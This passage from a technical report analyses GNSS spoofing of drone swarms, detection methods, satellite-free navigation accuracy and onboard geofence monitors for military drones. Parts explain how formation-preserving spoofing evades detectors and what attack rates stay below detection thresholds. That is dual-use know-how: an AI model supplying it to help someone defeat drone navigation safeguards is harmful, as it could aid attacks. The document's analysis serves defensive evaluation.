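If spoofing shifts every drone's reported position by the same offset, the distances between the reported positions still match the true distances between the drones. Comparing them with measured distances therefore can't reveal the attack, however accurate the measurements are. Park and Yoo reproduced a published detector that relies on this comparison. It flagged one simulated attack in 60, although its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of flights without an attack.

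The main test used eight simulated drones running ArduPilot's flight software. A false offset that grew by 20 centimetres per second drove all eight about 10.1 metres off course, and none of their built-in alarms went off in 20 runs. Four of the drones also had an absolute anchor, a source of position independent of satellites. The method used the distances between drones to reconstruct the shape of the formation and fitted that shape to the anchored positions. This reduced the median error of the four drones without anchors from about 10.1 to 0.39 metres.

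One anchor, a point whose true position is known, is enough to detect that all the drones' reported positions have shifted by the same amount. Recovering every drone's true position takes at least three anchors that are not in a straight line. Otherwise, the software cannot distinguish the formation from its mirror image.

The test involved no radio signals or real aircraft. The simulator supplied false coordinates directly, and the distances and anchor positions were true values with random errors added. The 0.39-metre error therefore depends heavily on how accurate the researchers assumed the anchors to be. In a separate test, the anchor was a simulated camera pointed down at coloured landmarks. It was accurate to about 6 centimetres within a range of roughly 4 metres, but its error rose sharply further out as the landmarks left its view. A drone on a long flight over enemy territory would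 need a different kind of anchor, probably with a larger error. The method also depends on most anchors giving genuine positions, and when half of them gave false ones, the error rose to 2.27 metres.

A slowly drifting anchor can hide an attack, because the alarm threshold has to allow for the drift. In the worst case, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack and cancels part of it. For an anchor that drifts at speed γ and an attack that begins at time tₛ in a flight of length T, Park and Yoo calculate the slowest detectable attack as

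v = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

plus an allowance for random error, which was about 1.3 centimetres per second in their simulations. If the attack starts a quarter of the way through the flight and the anchor drifts at 1 centimetre per second, the limit is about 4 centimetres per second. An attacker who stayed just below that for the remaining minute of an 80-second flight would shift the swarm by about 2.4 metres.

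It is difficult for a spoofer to shift every drone's satellite position by the same amount. With a single transmitter, all the drones report almost the same position, so the check detects the spoofing. The GNSS-WASP attack comes closer to an equal shift by using a separate transmitter for each satellite, placed a few kilometres from the swarm and in line with the satellite it imitates. A direction-sensing antenna would also be less likely to detect this attack, because each false signal arrives from roughly the same direction as the real one.

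In November, Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, described a way to detect this attack. A radio wave from a nearby transmitter is noticeably curved when it reaches the swarm, while one from a satellite is almost flat. Compared with a flat wave, the signal reaches a drone at distance q from the swarm's centre with an extra path of about

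q² / 2d

where d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, this is 20 centimetres. For a satellite 20,000 kilometres away, it is 0.05 millimetres. The attacker can delay a transmitter's signal, but the delay is the same for every drone, so it can't remove the curve.

In simulations of 16 drones in a formation 90 metres wide, the test detected transmitters at 5 kilometres in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods of straight flight, depending on the positions of the satellites. When the formation turned and the receivers measured speed very precisely, it detected them every time. The defence proposed with GNSS-WASP detected them in at most 5% of periods. The new test doesn't help a drone flying alone, because the extra path for receivers half a metre from the centre of an airframe is only 0.025 millimetres, far too small to measure.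 The test also can't measure how far the transmitters have shifted the swarm, only show that they are too close to be satellites.

### False alarms and late alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more spoofing but also rejects more genuine positions. At the 99.9% threshold and ten fixes a second, the consistency test rejects a genuine fix about every 100 seconds. Losing that fix has almost no effect because another arrives a tenth of a second later. A false alarm is much more serious when it triggers a failsafe that lands the drone or abandons its mission.

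ArduPilot's manual for ground vehicles warns that a low failsafe threshold may stop a vehicle unnecessarily during hard turns or on rough ground. The failsafe can also trigger correctly when there is no attack. A flight log in ArduPilot's multicopter manual shows a drone landing after its GPS reported wrong positions and speeds because of interference, probably from a powerful radio tower nearby.

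How many of a detector's alarms are false depends largely on how common spoofing is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 flights encounter spoofing, and a detector catches 90% of those attacks but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other flights. It produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If every alarm makes the drone land in enemy territory, the owner loses 49 correctly navigating drones to stop 18 spoofed ones. If half the flights encounter spoofing, the same detector produces 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. A setting that makes sense near a known spoofer may therefore be far too sensitive elsewhere.

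Park and Yoo's November test has a nominal false-alarm rate of one in 512 ten-second periods, or about one false alarm for every 85 minutes of flight. The rate in their largest simulation was somewhat lower. In the August study, Park and Yoo also tried a monitor that analysed each drone's innovations after the flight. It detected every attack at 2 centimetres per second or faster but raised an alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Ten runs are too few to show whether its true false-alarm rate is nearer 1% or 40%.

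A better detector can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes one for a drone whose controller is trained by reinforcement learning. Part of the controller estimates how well the flight is likely to go, and the detector looks for a change in the pattern of these estimates over time. In experiments on slow spoofing, it produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than conventional detectors.

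Attackers can also trigger alarms on purpose. If a drone lands whenever it detects spoofing, an attacker can force it down with an obviously false signal. Good detection protects the drone from being led somewhere else, but the attacker can still end its mission.

A correct alarm can also come too late. If an offset has grown by 1 metre per second for five minutes before the alarm, the position estimate is 300 metres off. Ignoring the satellites from then on does not remove that error, and dead reckoning adds more. The software could return to an estimate from before the attack if it had stored its earlier estimates and could detect when the attack began. In the August simulations, one method found the start of the attack to within 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on average, but only by using the absolute anchors.

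A drone that detects spoofing can reject the false position, but its geofence then has no reliable position to check, so the drone still can't determine whether it has crossed a border. To apply the limit again, it needs either genuine satellite signals, which a direction-sensing antenna may recover, or a position from another source, such as camera images matched to a map. Until then, it follows the default action its owner chose for an unknown position.

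## How accurately can a drone know its position without satellites?

A drone that has lost or rejected its satellite position can continue by dead reckoning, with an error that grows as it flies, or it can get an absolute fix by measuring something in its surroundings that identifies the place. An absolute fix doesn't depend on earlier estimates, so it removes the accumulated error. But it needs a map or a transmitter, and every method fails in some places or weather. On a long flight, a drone can use dead reckoning between fixes.

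In tests published in 2025 and 2026, the best map-matching methods came within about 2 to 40 metres of the true position on flights of a few kilometres over ground with many distinctive features. Magnetic navigation came within 500 metres to 2 kilometres on flights of several hundred kilometres. Dead reckoning over similar distances was sometimes 20 to 40 kilometres off.

### Inertial navigation

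Inertial navigation uses only accelerometers and gyroscopes, so an opponent has no signal to jam. The software adds up acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. A constant error in the measured acceleration, called a bias, goes through both sums, and the position error grows with the square of time:

error = ½ × b × t²

Here b is the bias and t is the time since the last fix. An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity (0.0098 metres per second squared) causes a position error of about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

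After ten minutes or so, the formula starts to overstate the error because it treats the Earth as flat. Accelerometers also respond to gravity, so the software has to calculate which way is down at the drone's estimated position and subtract gravity in that direction. If the estimate is several kilometres off, the calculated direction is slightly tilted. A small part of gravity then remains in the horizontal measurement and pulls the estimate back towards the true position. For an inertial system that allows for the Earth's curvature, the error is

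error = (b × R / g) × [1 − cos(t × √(g/R))]

where R is the Earth's radius and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the same bias, this is 5% less than the simple formula after ten minutes and 17% less after twenty. The error peaks at 12.7 kilometres after 42 minutes and then shrinks again.

With cheap sensors, the simple formula can greatly underestimate the position error because it leaves out gyroscope drift. This drift gradually tilts the calculated vertical, which adds a position error that grows with the cube of time. A drift of 10 degrees an hour causes an error of about 17 metres after one minute and about 17 kilometres after ten. Both formulas also assume a constant heading. If the drone turns round, the accelerometer's bias turns with it and starts to counteract the earlier error.

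Better sensors greatly reduce position error. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports using a high-end inertial system with an initial accelerometer bias below 100 millionths of gravity. On its own, that bias would cause less than 2 metres of error after a minute and less than 180 metres after ten.

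### Measuring speed and heading

If a drone measures its speed directly, its software has to add up the measurements only once to calculate position, so a constant speed error produces a position error that grows in proportion to time. The simplest equipment for this is an airspeed sensor and a compass, but the drone must then rely on its estimate of the wind.

In February 2025, Muradoğlu and colleagues at Q-CTRL, an Australian company that makes quantum sensors, flew their inertial system in a Cessna light aircraft near Griffith, Australia. After 365 kilometres, its position estimate was off by 19.3 kilometres with only airspeed to aid the system, and by 319 metres with a three-dimensional velocity measurement instead. Wind probably caused the difference. A Cessna of this type takes about an hour and a quarter to fly that far, and an unmeasured wind of 4 metres per second would carry it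 about 18 kilometres in that time.

A compass error shifts the estimated position sideways by about 17 metres per kilometre flown for each degree of error. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) reports compass errors of up to 30 degrees on a drone in Germany and found compasses unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete. An uncorrected error of 30 degrees would put the drone half a kilometre to one side after a kilometre.

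Optical flow avoids errors from wind by measuring speed over the ground. The software multiplies the angular speed of the ground in the downward camera's picture by the drone's height above the ground, so any error in height causes an equal percentage error in speed. Suppose a drone's barometer reads 100 metres above the launch site as the drone passes over a plateau 20 metres higher than that site. The drone is 80 metres above the ground, so it overestimates its speed by 25% unless it has a rangefinder to measure its distance from the ground.

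Visual odometry tracks many points from one picture to the next and calculates how the camera has moved and turned. An extension of it, simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), also builds a map during the flight and corrects the drone's estimated path when it returns to a place it has already passed. That correction rarely helps a strike drone, because it flies one way.

*Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj, 2026) tested five programs, all developed by other groups, that estimate a drone's position from camera images. The programs received pictures from a single downward camera and no inertial data. On five short flights at 110 to 120 metres, the best had an average horizontal error of 0.53% of the distance flown. The program that did best across all the tests averaged 2.88%. On three simulated flights of 57 to 84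 kilometres over cities, all but one of the results were between 1.1 and 3.8 kilometres off. None of the programs produced a usable track from the long helicopter flights, and most of the height estimates from the simulated and helicopter footage were wrong by more than 100 metres.

The simulated routes were unusually hard because each compressed the whole flight into 100 seconds of video. But the scoring was generous, because Spagnolo and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled each calculated track to best fit the true one before measuring the error, which a drone in flight can't do. This would remove a constant heading error of 3 degrees from the score, although in flight that error would put the drone 52 metres to one side for every kilometre flown, or about 5% of the distance.

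Adding inertial sensors to a single camera helps the software judge scale and steadies its estimate of the camera's angle. Even so, *Lights Out* (Allen and Greeff, 2026) reports that the typical drift in estimated position can exceed 1% to 3% of the distance flown on flights of a few kilometres. If that rate held for 300 kilometres, the estimate would be off by 3 to 9 kilometres.

### Matching the ground to a map

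A drone can get an absolute fix by comparing its camera images with stored satellite pictures. The software looks for the part of the map that best matches the current view and calculates the camera's position from the alignment. *SASGeo* (2026) lists altitude, season, light, viewing angle and the age of the map as reasons the two pictures may look very different.

*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes a method that avoids some of these problems by matching the arrangement of buildings rather than their appearance. A neural network picks out the buildings in each frame, and the software joins the frames into a small map. It connects neighbouring buildings into triangles and describes each triangle by its angles, its size and the shapes of its buildings. It then searches a public database of building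 outlines for similar triangles. Each match counts as a vote for a location, and votes from false matches tend to be scattered, while those from correct matches agree.

On seven real flights of 0.4 to 3.2 kilometres, at a height of about 100 metres, the method located the drone every time when the search radius was 9 kilometres, with final errors of 4 to 38 metres. With a radius of 12 kilometres, it failed on two flights and had errors of 8 to 41 metres on the other five. The search radius limits how far the drone can fly by dead reckoning before it uses the method. Q-CTRL's airspeed-aided inertial system, with an error of 5.3% of the distance flown, would be more than 9 kilometres off after about 170 kilometres. The method also needs buildings, so it can't help over forest, fields or sea.

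Ordinary cameras work poorly in the dark. Allen and Greeff instead used a thermal camera and matched its images to a three-dimensional map they had made in daylight. Software labelled both the map and the thermal image with categories such as building, road, tree and water, then shifted the map until the edges of its labelled areas lined up with those in the image.

Over 6.5 kilometres of night flights, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 2.18 metres, and 6% of the position estimates were off by more than 5 metres. Allen and Greeff processed the data after the flights. In one flight, most of the large errors occurred in three small areas, two with large roofs and one with a shoreline that the software had misplaced. The method also performed badly at 50 metres, where a single type of surface often filled the picture.

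The 2.18-metre figure is "bias-corrected", so it appears to leave out any constant offset between the estimated and true positions. Such an offset would displace every boundary by the same amount. The software searches only within 30 metres of the position it already has. At a drift of 1% to 3% of the distance flown, a drone's true position could be outside that area after 1 to 3 kilometres without a fix. Allen and Greeff flew each mapping flight and night flight on the same date, while an army would usually have only older satellite pictures of enemy territory.

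Drone maker UAVOS claims that its visual navigation compensates for cloud, haze, low light, snow and vegetation growth (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Vision Based Navigation Tested in GNSS Denied Conditions*, 2026). Muradoğlu and colleagues write that terrain cameras fail in poor visibility and over featureless areas such as oceans and deserts. Both UAVOS and Muradoğlu's company have products to sell, but software can't match ground that thick cloud hides completely.

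### Matching the height of the ground

Cruise missiles have long used terrain height matching. An altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground along the flight path, and software matches this profile against a stored elevation map. The method works at night, but it works less well over flat country, where the profile is much the same everywhere.

Werner and colleagues applied a similar idea to a small, low-flying drone with a laser scanner (lidar). The drone measured the heights of nearby trees and buildings, and its software tried to match sharp changes in height to those on a public map. The software kept many candidate positions, moved them according to the drone's visual odometry and favoured those that fitted the map.

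The team won a competition that Germany's innovation agency SPRIN-D held at the Erding airbase in Bavaria. Drones had to fly below 25 metres without satellite navigation, and the organisers banned teams from surveying the area beforehand. On six flights of about a kilometre, the method's typical error was 6 to 11 metres, compared with 8 to 53 metres for odometry corrected by compass. Height matching made the estimate slightly worse on two flights, one over forest and one over mixed urban and open ground.

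These figures come from the winning team, which had to reconstruct the drone's true path from landmarks, with an uncertainty of up to 5 metres. The results of the whole competition are stronger evidence that flying low without satellite navigation is hard. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and those that tried to match satellite pictures found the method highly unreliable so close to the ground. The winning drone averaged less than 2 metres per second, about 25 times slower than a long-range attack drone, partly because it could scan only a small area around it.

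### Magnetic anomalies and stars

Geologists have mapped the small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field caused by rocks in the crust. A drone can estimate its position by measuring the field as it flies and finding the track on the map that best fits the measurements. This works in cloud and darkness and is very hard to jam. But the variations are only about 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, in a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. Interference from the aircraft can be hundreds of times stronger than the variations, so the software has to estimate and subtract it continuously.

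Q-CTRL's system, aided by an airspeed sensor, was 515 metres off after flying 365 kilometres at an altitude of about 1,100 metres. On two flights at altitudes of about 4,600 to 5,800 metres, it was about 2 kilometres off, after 300 kilometres on one and 580 kilometres on the other. The error of a method like this doesn't build up with distance, so it makes little sense to express it as a percentage of distance flown. The company also reports a best result of 22 metres, but that flight used a three-dimensional velocity measurement, and the company describes only the airspeed version as working under complete denial of satellite navigation.

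Q-CTRL ran these trials itself, and it presents the 515-metre error as 38 times better than the inertial system's 19.3 kilometres on the same flight. That system's accelerometer bias alone should cause an error of at most about 1.3 kilometres, so the comparison probably reflects the wind more than the performance of good inertial sensors. The 515-metre figure doesn't depend on this comparison. Muradoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that magnetic maps are missing or poor in some areas, particularly at sea, and that rare solar storms can mask the magnetic variations.

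Stars can also give a position. Identifying the stars in a camera image gives the camera's orientation relative to the sky, and an inclinometer measures which way is down. *Design and construction of a high resolution, portable and low-cost positioner* (2018) describes how to combine the two measurements to find latitude and longitude. *Positioning optimization of a low cast portable star tracker* (Izadmehr and Khakian Ghom, 2018) reports an accuracy of about 200 metres with a portable instrument, using observations from 50 nights.

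This would be much harder on a flying drone because it requires an extremely precise measurement of the vertical. An error of one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) in the vertical shifts the calculated position by almost 2 kilometres. A slight acceleration affects an inclinometer in the same way as a tilt, so an undetected acceleration of one thousandth of gravity shifts the position by 6.4 kilometres. The drone also needs an accurate clock. Because the Earth rotates, a clock error of one minute shifts the position by about 16 kilometres east or west at the latitude of Lithuania. A drone that had set its clock from a spoofed satellite signal could therefore calculate the wrong position even when it observed the real stars.

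### Other radio signals

Ground beacons work on the same principle as navigation satellites, but they transmit from masts at known locations. Three masts are enough for a horizontal position because the receiver doesn't have to solve for height. Mobile phone masts can also serve as beacons. Their signals are usually much stronger than those from satellites, so jamming them takes more power. Muradoğlu and colleagues point out that opponents can still jam and spoof beacons. The drone's owner also has to find usable transmitters in or near enemy territory, where the enemy can switch them off.

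Communications satellites in low orbit are harder to switch off. As one passes overhead, the frequency of its signal shifts at the drone's receiver, like the pitch of a passing siren. The pattern of the shift depends on where the receiver is, so the drone can measure it to estimate its position. A satellite 1,000 kilometres away also produces a signal about 400 times stronger than one 20,000 kilometres away that transmits with the same power, which makes jamming harder but still possible. The Spanish-led project to develop this method for drones has no results from realistic flights yet.

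### The test results compared

| Method | Error | Test conditions | Tested by | Equipment | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial system with airspeed | 19 km after 365 km; 40 km on two high-altitude flights | Light aircraft, Australia, 2025 | A company selling an alternative | High-end inertial system | Unmeasured wind |
| Visual odometry | 0.5% of distance at best on short flights; kilometres on long ones | Real and simulated footage, no inertial sensors | Independent university team | Ordinary camera; up to 30 GB of graphics memory for some programs | Darkness, cloud, water, uniform terrain |
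| Building outlines | 4–41 m when it succeeds | Seven flights at about 100 m over one metropolitan area | Its developers | Downward camera and a public database | Countryside, cloud, darkness, outdated data |
| Thermal camera and 3D map | 2.2 m after bias correction | 6.5 km of night flights at 100–175 m | Its developers | Thermal camera, consumer graphics card, daytime mapping flight | Large roofs, water, changed vegetation |
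| Lidar height matching | 6–11 m | Six flights of about 1 km below 25 m | Its developers, in a competition | Lidar, on a drone under 25 kg | Open fields, high speed |
| Magnetic anomalies | 515 m at low altitude; about 2 km at high altitude | Light aircraft, flights of 300–580 km | Its maker | About 4 litres, plus an inertial system | Weak anomalies, poor maps, solar storms |
| Star sighting | About 200 m | Observations from 50 nights, not a flight test | Its developers | Portable, low-cost instrument | Cloud, daylight, acceleration, wrong time |

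### What drones in Ukraine use

Published accuracy figures for drones in the war are scarce and come mostly from manufacturers. razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed* reports that the director of Perun, a Ukrainian drone maker, claimed on television on 7 April that its optical navigation finds the drone's coordinates with an error of up to 5%. The article doesn't specify what the 5% is a percentage of. The most natural reading is the distance flown since the last good position, because drift is usually quoted that way. The error would then be up to 500 metres after 10 kilometres and 15 kilometres after 300, which would make the system useless for enforcing a border after a long flight without a fix. If it is 5% of the drone's height, the error at 300 metres would be up to 15 metres, which is better than most of the methods in the table.

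The same article describes two other systems but gives no accuracy for either. A system from Vermeer, an American-Ukrainian company, gets absolute fixes by matching video from up to four infrared cameras to two- and three-dimensional terrain maps. KrattWorks, an Estonian company, has a neural network that navigates by landmarks and lets a drone continue its mission after losing both its radio link and its satellite position.

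Ukraine presented the Sichen, a long-range attack drone reportedly in use since 2023, at an exhibition in Kyiv in April 2026 (DroneXL, 2026). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Presents Sichen* cites figures from the display, a range of up to 1,400 kilometres and a strike accuracy of up to 20 metres. It adds that the drone can operate under active electronic warfare, but gives no separate accuracy for those conditions. An error of 20 metres after 1,400 kilometres is 0.0014% of the distance, far lower than any dead-reckoning error in the table. If the figure is right, the Sichen must get absolute position fixes, recognise its target or still receive satellite signals near the end of its flight.

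It isn't clear how the Sichen navigates. Defense News mentions it directly after describing newer Ukrainian models with direction-sensing antennas, cameras and inertial backups, which suggests that the Sichen has them too. But Army Recognition's *Ukraine Unveils New 1,400 km Sichen Drone for Precision Strikes* says that Ukraine has not published how the drone is guided and that any detailed description would be speculative. The display figures also came without test conditions, so it isn't possible to tell from them how often the drone comes within 20 metres.

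In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, an industry representative says that some advanced long-range drones navigate by comparing what their sensors detect with stored satellite and terrain data. These drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and they usually follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. If a drone's position estimate drifted by 1% to 3% of the distance flown and it got no fix inside the strip, the estimate would be off by 0.6 to 1.8 kilometres on the far side. If the interference continued beyond the strip, the drone would need position fixes from its stored data.

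A rocket strike in Ukraine provides some indirect evidence of accuracy. In 2024 Ukrainian forces flew a V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone made by Shield AI, 95 kilometres into contested territory. It found a Russian air defence battery and sent back coordinates that were used to strike it successfully. The drone's software estimates position from cameras, inertial sensors and, when available, GPS. CSIS doesn't say whether GPS was working when the drone measured the battery's position, so the strike doesn't prove that the software could have located the battery accurately enough without satellites.

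### Following a route and respecting a boundary

A drone can follow a route with a fairly poor position estimate, as long as it gets close enough to each landmark to recognise it. Enforcing a boundary is harder, because the estimate has to be on the correct side of the line wherever the drone is, including places it was never meant to go. A drone that stores pictures only of a strip along its planned route can correct small errors within that strip. If it drifts out, possibly towards a border, it has no stored pictures to match against the ground. To enforce the border, it would also need a map of the ground on the far side.

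Accuracy figures for map matching often leave out the failures that matter most for a geofence. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts a fix as successful if it is within 25 metres and excludes stretches with errors above 50 metres from its average. Suppose a drone is 10 metres off for 90% of a flight and 2 kilometres off for the rest. This method would give an average error of 10 metres, but the average over the whole flight is 209 metres. An operator might accept the bad stretches if the drone recovers its position before reaching the target. If one of them falls beside a border, though, the drone may cross without detecting the breach.

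A wrong match can also be much worse than no match, because two similar villages may be many kilometres apart. *SASGeo* proposes that the software withhold a fix when the evidence is weak, but tests the idea only on synthetic data. Withholding a fix avoids a false position but leaves the drone relying on dead reckoning for longer.

A drone's position error can be worse over water. Much of the border between Estonia and Russia runs through Lake Peipus, where a downward camera would show only water. At 185 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about ten minutes to cross 30 kilometres of lake. During that time it would estimate its position mainly from its airspeed, and an error of 2 metres per second in its wind estimate would put it about 1.2 kilometres off.

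A drone can rely on dead reckoning to respect a boundary only for a limited time after a good fix. At a drift of 2%, the error reaches 5 kilometres after 250 kilometres of flight. Magnetic navigation could enforce a national border if the drone stayed several kilometres away from it, but its errors of 500 metres or more are too large to protect a single hospital. Methods that match buildings, thermal images or heights can be accurate enough for that, but in the tests they worked over well-mapped ground with distinctive features. A hospital in a city changed by months of shelling may no longer match the map.

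Many small attack drones have a terminal guidance system, which lets a pilot select a target on the screen and then steers the drone into it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for this at about $50 to $100. The software tracks a patch of the camera image and doesn't need to calculate the drone's position. Another widely used system, VGI-9, has a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction to get the drone through a jammed area, but holding a course doesn't reveal whether the drone has crossed a boundary on the way.

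A long-range drone hitting its target is weak evidence that it navigated accurately, because an operator may have steered the last part of the flight. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route autonomously, but its final approach is mainly manual. An operator who recognises the refinery can correct an error of several kilometres in the last few minutes, but the same error an hour earlier could have taken the drone through a neighbouring country's airspace.

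## Can an onboard monitor enforce a forbidden area when position is uncertain?

A runtime monitor is a small, separate function on a drone that checks a limit during flight and can override the autopilot. An autopilot runs a lot of software, and a fault in any of it could disable a geofence on the same computer. A monitor with its own processor can still enforce the limit after such a fault. But it also needs the drone's position, and if that position is wrong, it can miss a breach just as the autopilot would. Its designer can allow for position error by adding a margin around the forbidden area. After a long flight without satellite navigation, that margin may have to be far larger than the area.

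### Monitors that run apart from the autopilot

*Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* (Stevens and Atkins, 2016) proposes a geofence with its own sensors, processor and software. The University of Michigan design passes the pilot's commands through unchanged until the drone reaches a boundary, then responds in one of three ways. "Shared control" removes only the part of a command that would take the drone across the boundary, so a drone ordered north-east at a northern boundary continues east. "Return to launch" flies the drone back to its starting point. "Local loiter" moves it a short distance inside the boundary and gives control back to the pilot.

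All three worked as designed in simulation, although a drone in local loiter bounced off the boundary repeatedly if its commands kept sending it there. But the simulated geofence took its position from the autopilot's own navigation, with no added error, so the study did not test whether the override still works when the position is wrong. Stevens and Atkins left the effect of position accuracy on the trigger point to future work.

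NASA built and flew a monitor called Safeguard, which Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD*. It works independently of the autopilot and has three boundaries for each area. The hard boundary is the limit itself. The terminate boundary is set back from the hard boundary by the furthest the drone could travel after an emergency stop is triggered. The warning boundary is set back further still. When the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the drone away. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats the autopilot as failed and signals a separate mechanism, which might cut the motors or open a parachute.

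A drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring wind and air resistance, the distance is

ε = v × √(2h/g)

where v is its speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 8 metres per second and a height of 30 metres, ε is about 20 metres. For a drone flying at a Shahed's speed of 185 kilometres an hour at 1,000 metres, it is about 730.

Safeguard is simple enough for its developers to check thoroughly, and they used mathematical proof to verify the software that detects boundary violations. Safeguard uses two methods to determine whether the drone is inside an area. One draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. Using both methods protects against an error in either calculation, but both use the same position, so their agreement is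 not evidence that the position is right.

In one set of flights, a drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while carrying Safeguard, which was not connected to the drone's controls. Young and colleagues found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, a drone flew along a street at 8 metres per second towards a forbidden intersection, and Safeguard's warnings made it turn back three times. When the team made the autopilot ignore the warnings, Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the forbidden area. NASA also describes a test in which Safeguard shut down a drone in flight and the drone fell into a safety net. Ancel (2024) describes later NASA flights that added real-time risk assessment to a monitor that also runs independently of the autopilot.

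These are good results against a faulty autopilot. The Safeguard team also flew close to buildings to degrade GPS reception, but reported no spoofing tests.

### How the monitor and the autopilot fail together

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables two safeguards at once. Suppose independent software faults disable the autopilot's geofence on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor on one flight in 1,000. Both then fail on one flight in a million. If spoofing also gives both devices the same false position on one flight in 100, both can miss a breach on one flight in 100, and improving the software of either barely changes that figure.

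Young and colleagues call reliance on satellite navigation a single point of failure and argue that a monitor needs better positioning than the autopilot it supervises. According to the trade site DroneBelow, Safeguard contains its own high-grade GPS receiver, separate from the drone's. The second receiver protects against a fault in the first, but a spoofer's signals reach both. Unless the better receiver rejects those signals, both compute the same false position.

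For its tests, NASA therefore chose a second source of position called Locata, which uses a network of small ground transmitters. These signals don't depend on GPS, but someone has to install the transmitters, which is harder in enemy territory than at a research centre. On a long flight, the monitor would need something like map matching or magnetic navigation, which have their own errors and gaps in coverage.

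When two independent position sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the satellite position is 3 kilometres inside a border and the camera position is 1 kilometre beyond it, a cautious monitor has to treat the drone as having crossed. An attacker can therefore trigger the override with a crude false signal. With three independent sources, the monitor can use the two that agree, as long as the attacker has falsified only one.

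Elapsed time gives a much rougher limit on position that spoofing can't affect. If the crew knows the launch site and the monitor has an internal clock that starts at power-on, the drone must be within

(v + w) × t

of the launch site, where v is its maximum airspeed, w the strongest plausible wind and t the time since launch. At 185 kilometres an hour in a wind of 10 metres per second, a drone needs at least 27 minutes to reach a border 100 kilometres away. Until then, the monitor can rule out a crossing without any navigation at all. But the possible area grows by more than 3 kilometres in every direction each minute, so this limit soon becomes useless for protecting anything near the route.

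### How wide the margin has to be

A monitor has to act before the position estimate reaches the boundary, because the drone may be closer than the estimate shows and cannot stop or turn at once. The margin is the sum of three distances:

m = kσ + v·t + s

Here σ is the typical position error in the direction of the boundary, and k is a multiplier that depends on how often the owner will accept an error larger than kσ. For normally distributed errors, a k of 3.1 leaves a chance of about one in 1,000 that the drone is closer to the boundary than the margin allows. The second term is the distance the drone covers at ground speed v during the reaction time t. The third, s, is the distance it needs to stop or turn.

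Stevens and Atkins, in *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, derive s from the drone's performance. A multicopter needs v²/2a, the same stopping distance as in PX4's manual. An aeroplane in still air needs its turning radius V/ω, where V is its airspeed and ω its turn rate in radians per second. With a tailwind W, it travels further towards the boundary during the turn:

s = (V/ω) × √(1 − W²/V²) + (W/ω) × arccos(−W/V)

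A drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour and banking at 30 degrees has a turning radius of about 470 metres. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it needs about 620 metres to turn.

| | Multicopter at 12 m/s, good satellite fixes | Long-range drone, good satellite fixes | Long-range drone, up to 5 km position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 16 m | 16 m | 5,000 m |
| Reaction (1 s for the multicopter, 2 s for the others) | 12 m | 123 m | 123 m |
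| Stopping or turning | 24 m | 618 m | 618 m |
| Total margin | 52 m | about 760 m | about 5,700 m |

With good satellite fixes, the long-range drone's margin is mostly turning distance, so a more agile drone could fly closer to the boundary. After a long flight without fixes, the margin is almost all position error, so reacting faster or turning more tightly would do little to reduce it.

A keep-out area grows by the margin, while a keep-in area shrinks by it. When software redraws an irregular shape, short edges can disappear and the new boundary can cross itself. Stevens and Atkins remove corners until the boundary is valid. If fewer than three corners remain, the software has found no valid boundary, and the owner has to change the area or the margin.

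### Protection levels

Aviation has a formal way to allow for position error. A protection level is a bound that the error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability, such as

P(|e| > PL) ≤ 10⁻⁷

where e is the position error and PL the protection level. A receiver calculates PL from the positions of the satellites in the sky and from assumptions about how large their errors are and how often they fail. Each type of operation also has an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. If PL exceeds the alert limit, the crew can't rely on satellite navigation for that operation, even if the position happens to be accurate.

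A monitor could use the protection level (PL) as its margin in place of kσ. If errors along one axis are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a multiplier of about 5.3 leaves a one-in-ten-million chance that the error exceeds PL, which is then about 27 metres. The margin would widen automatically when the satellites were badly placed.

This calculation assumes that satellite faults are rare and usually affect one satellite at a time, but a spoofer falsifies all the signals consistently. A receiver can therefore compute a protection level of 27 metres while its position estimate is 3 kilometres off. No choice of k solves this, because the attacker chooses the error, and it doesn't follow the distribution used to set k.

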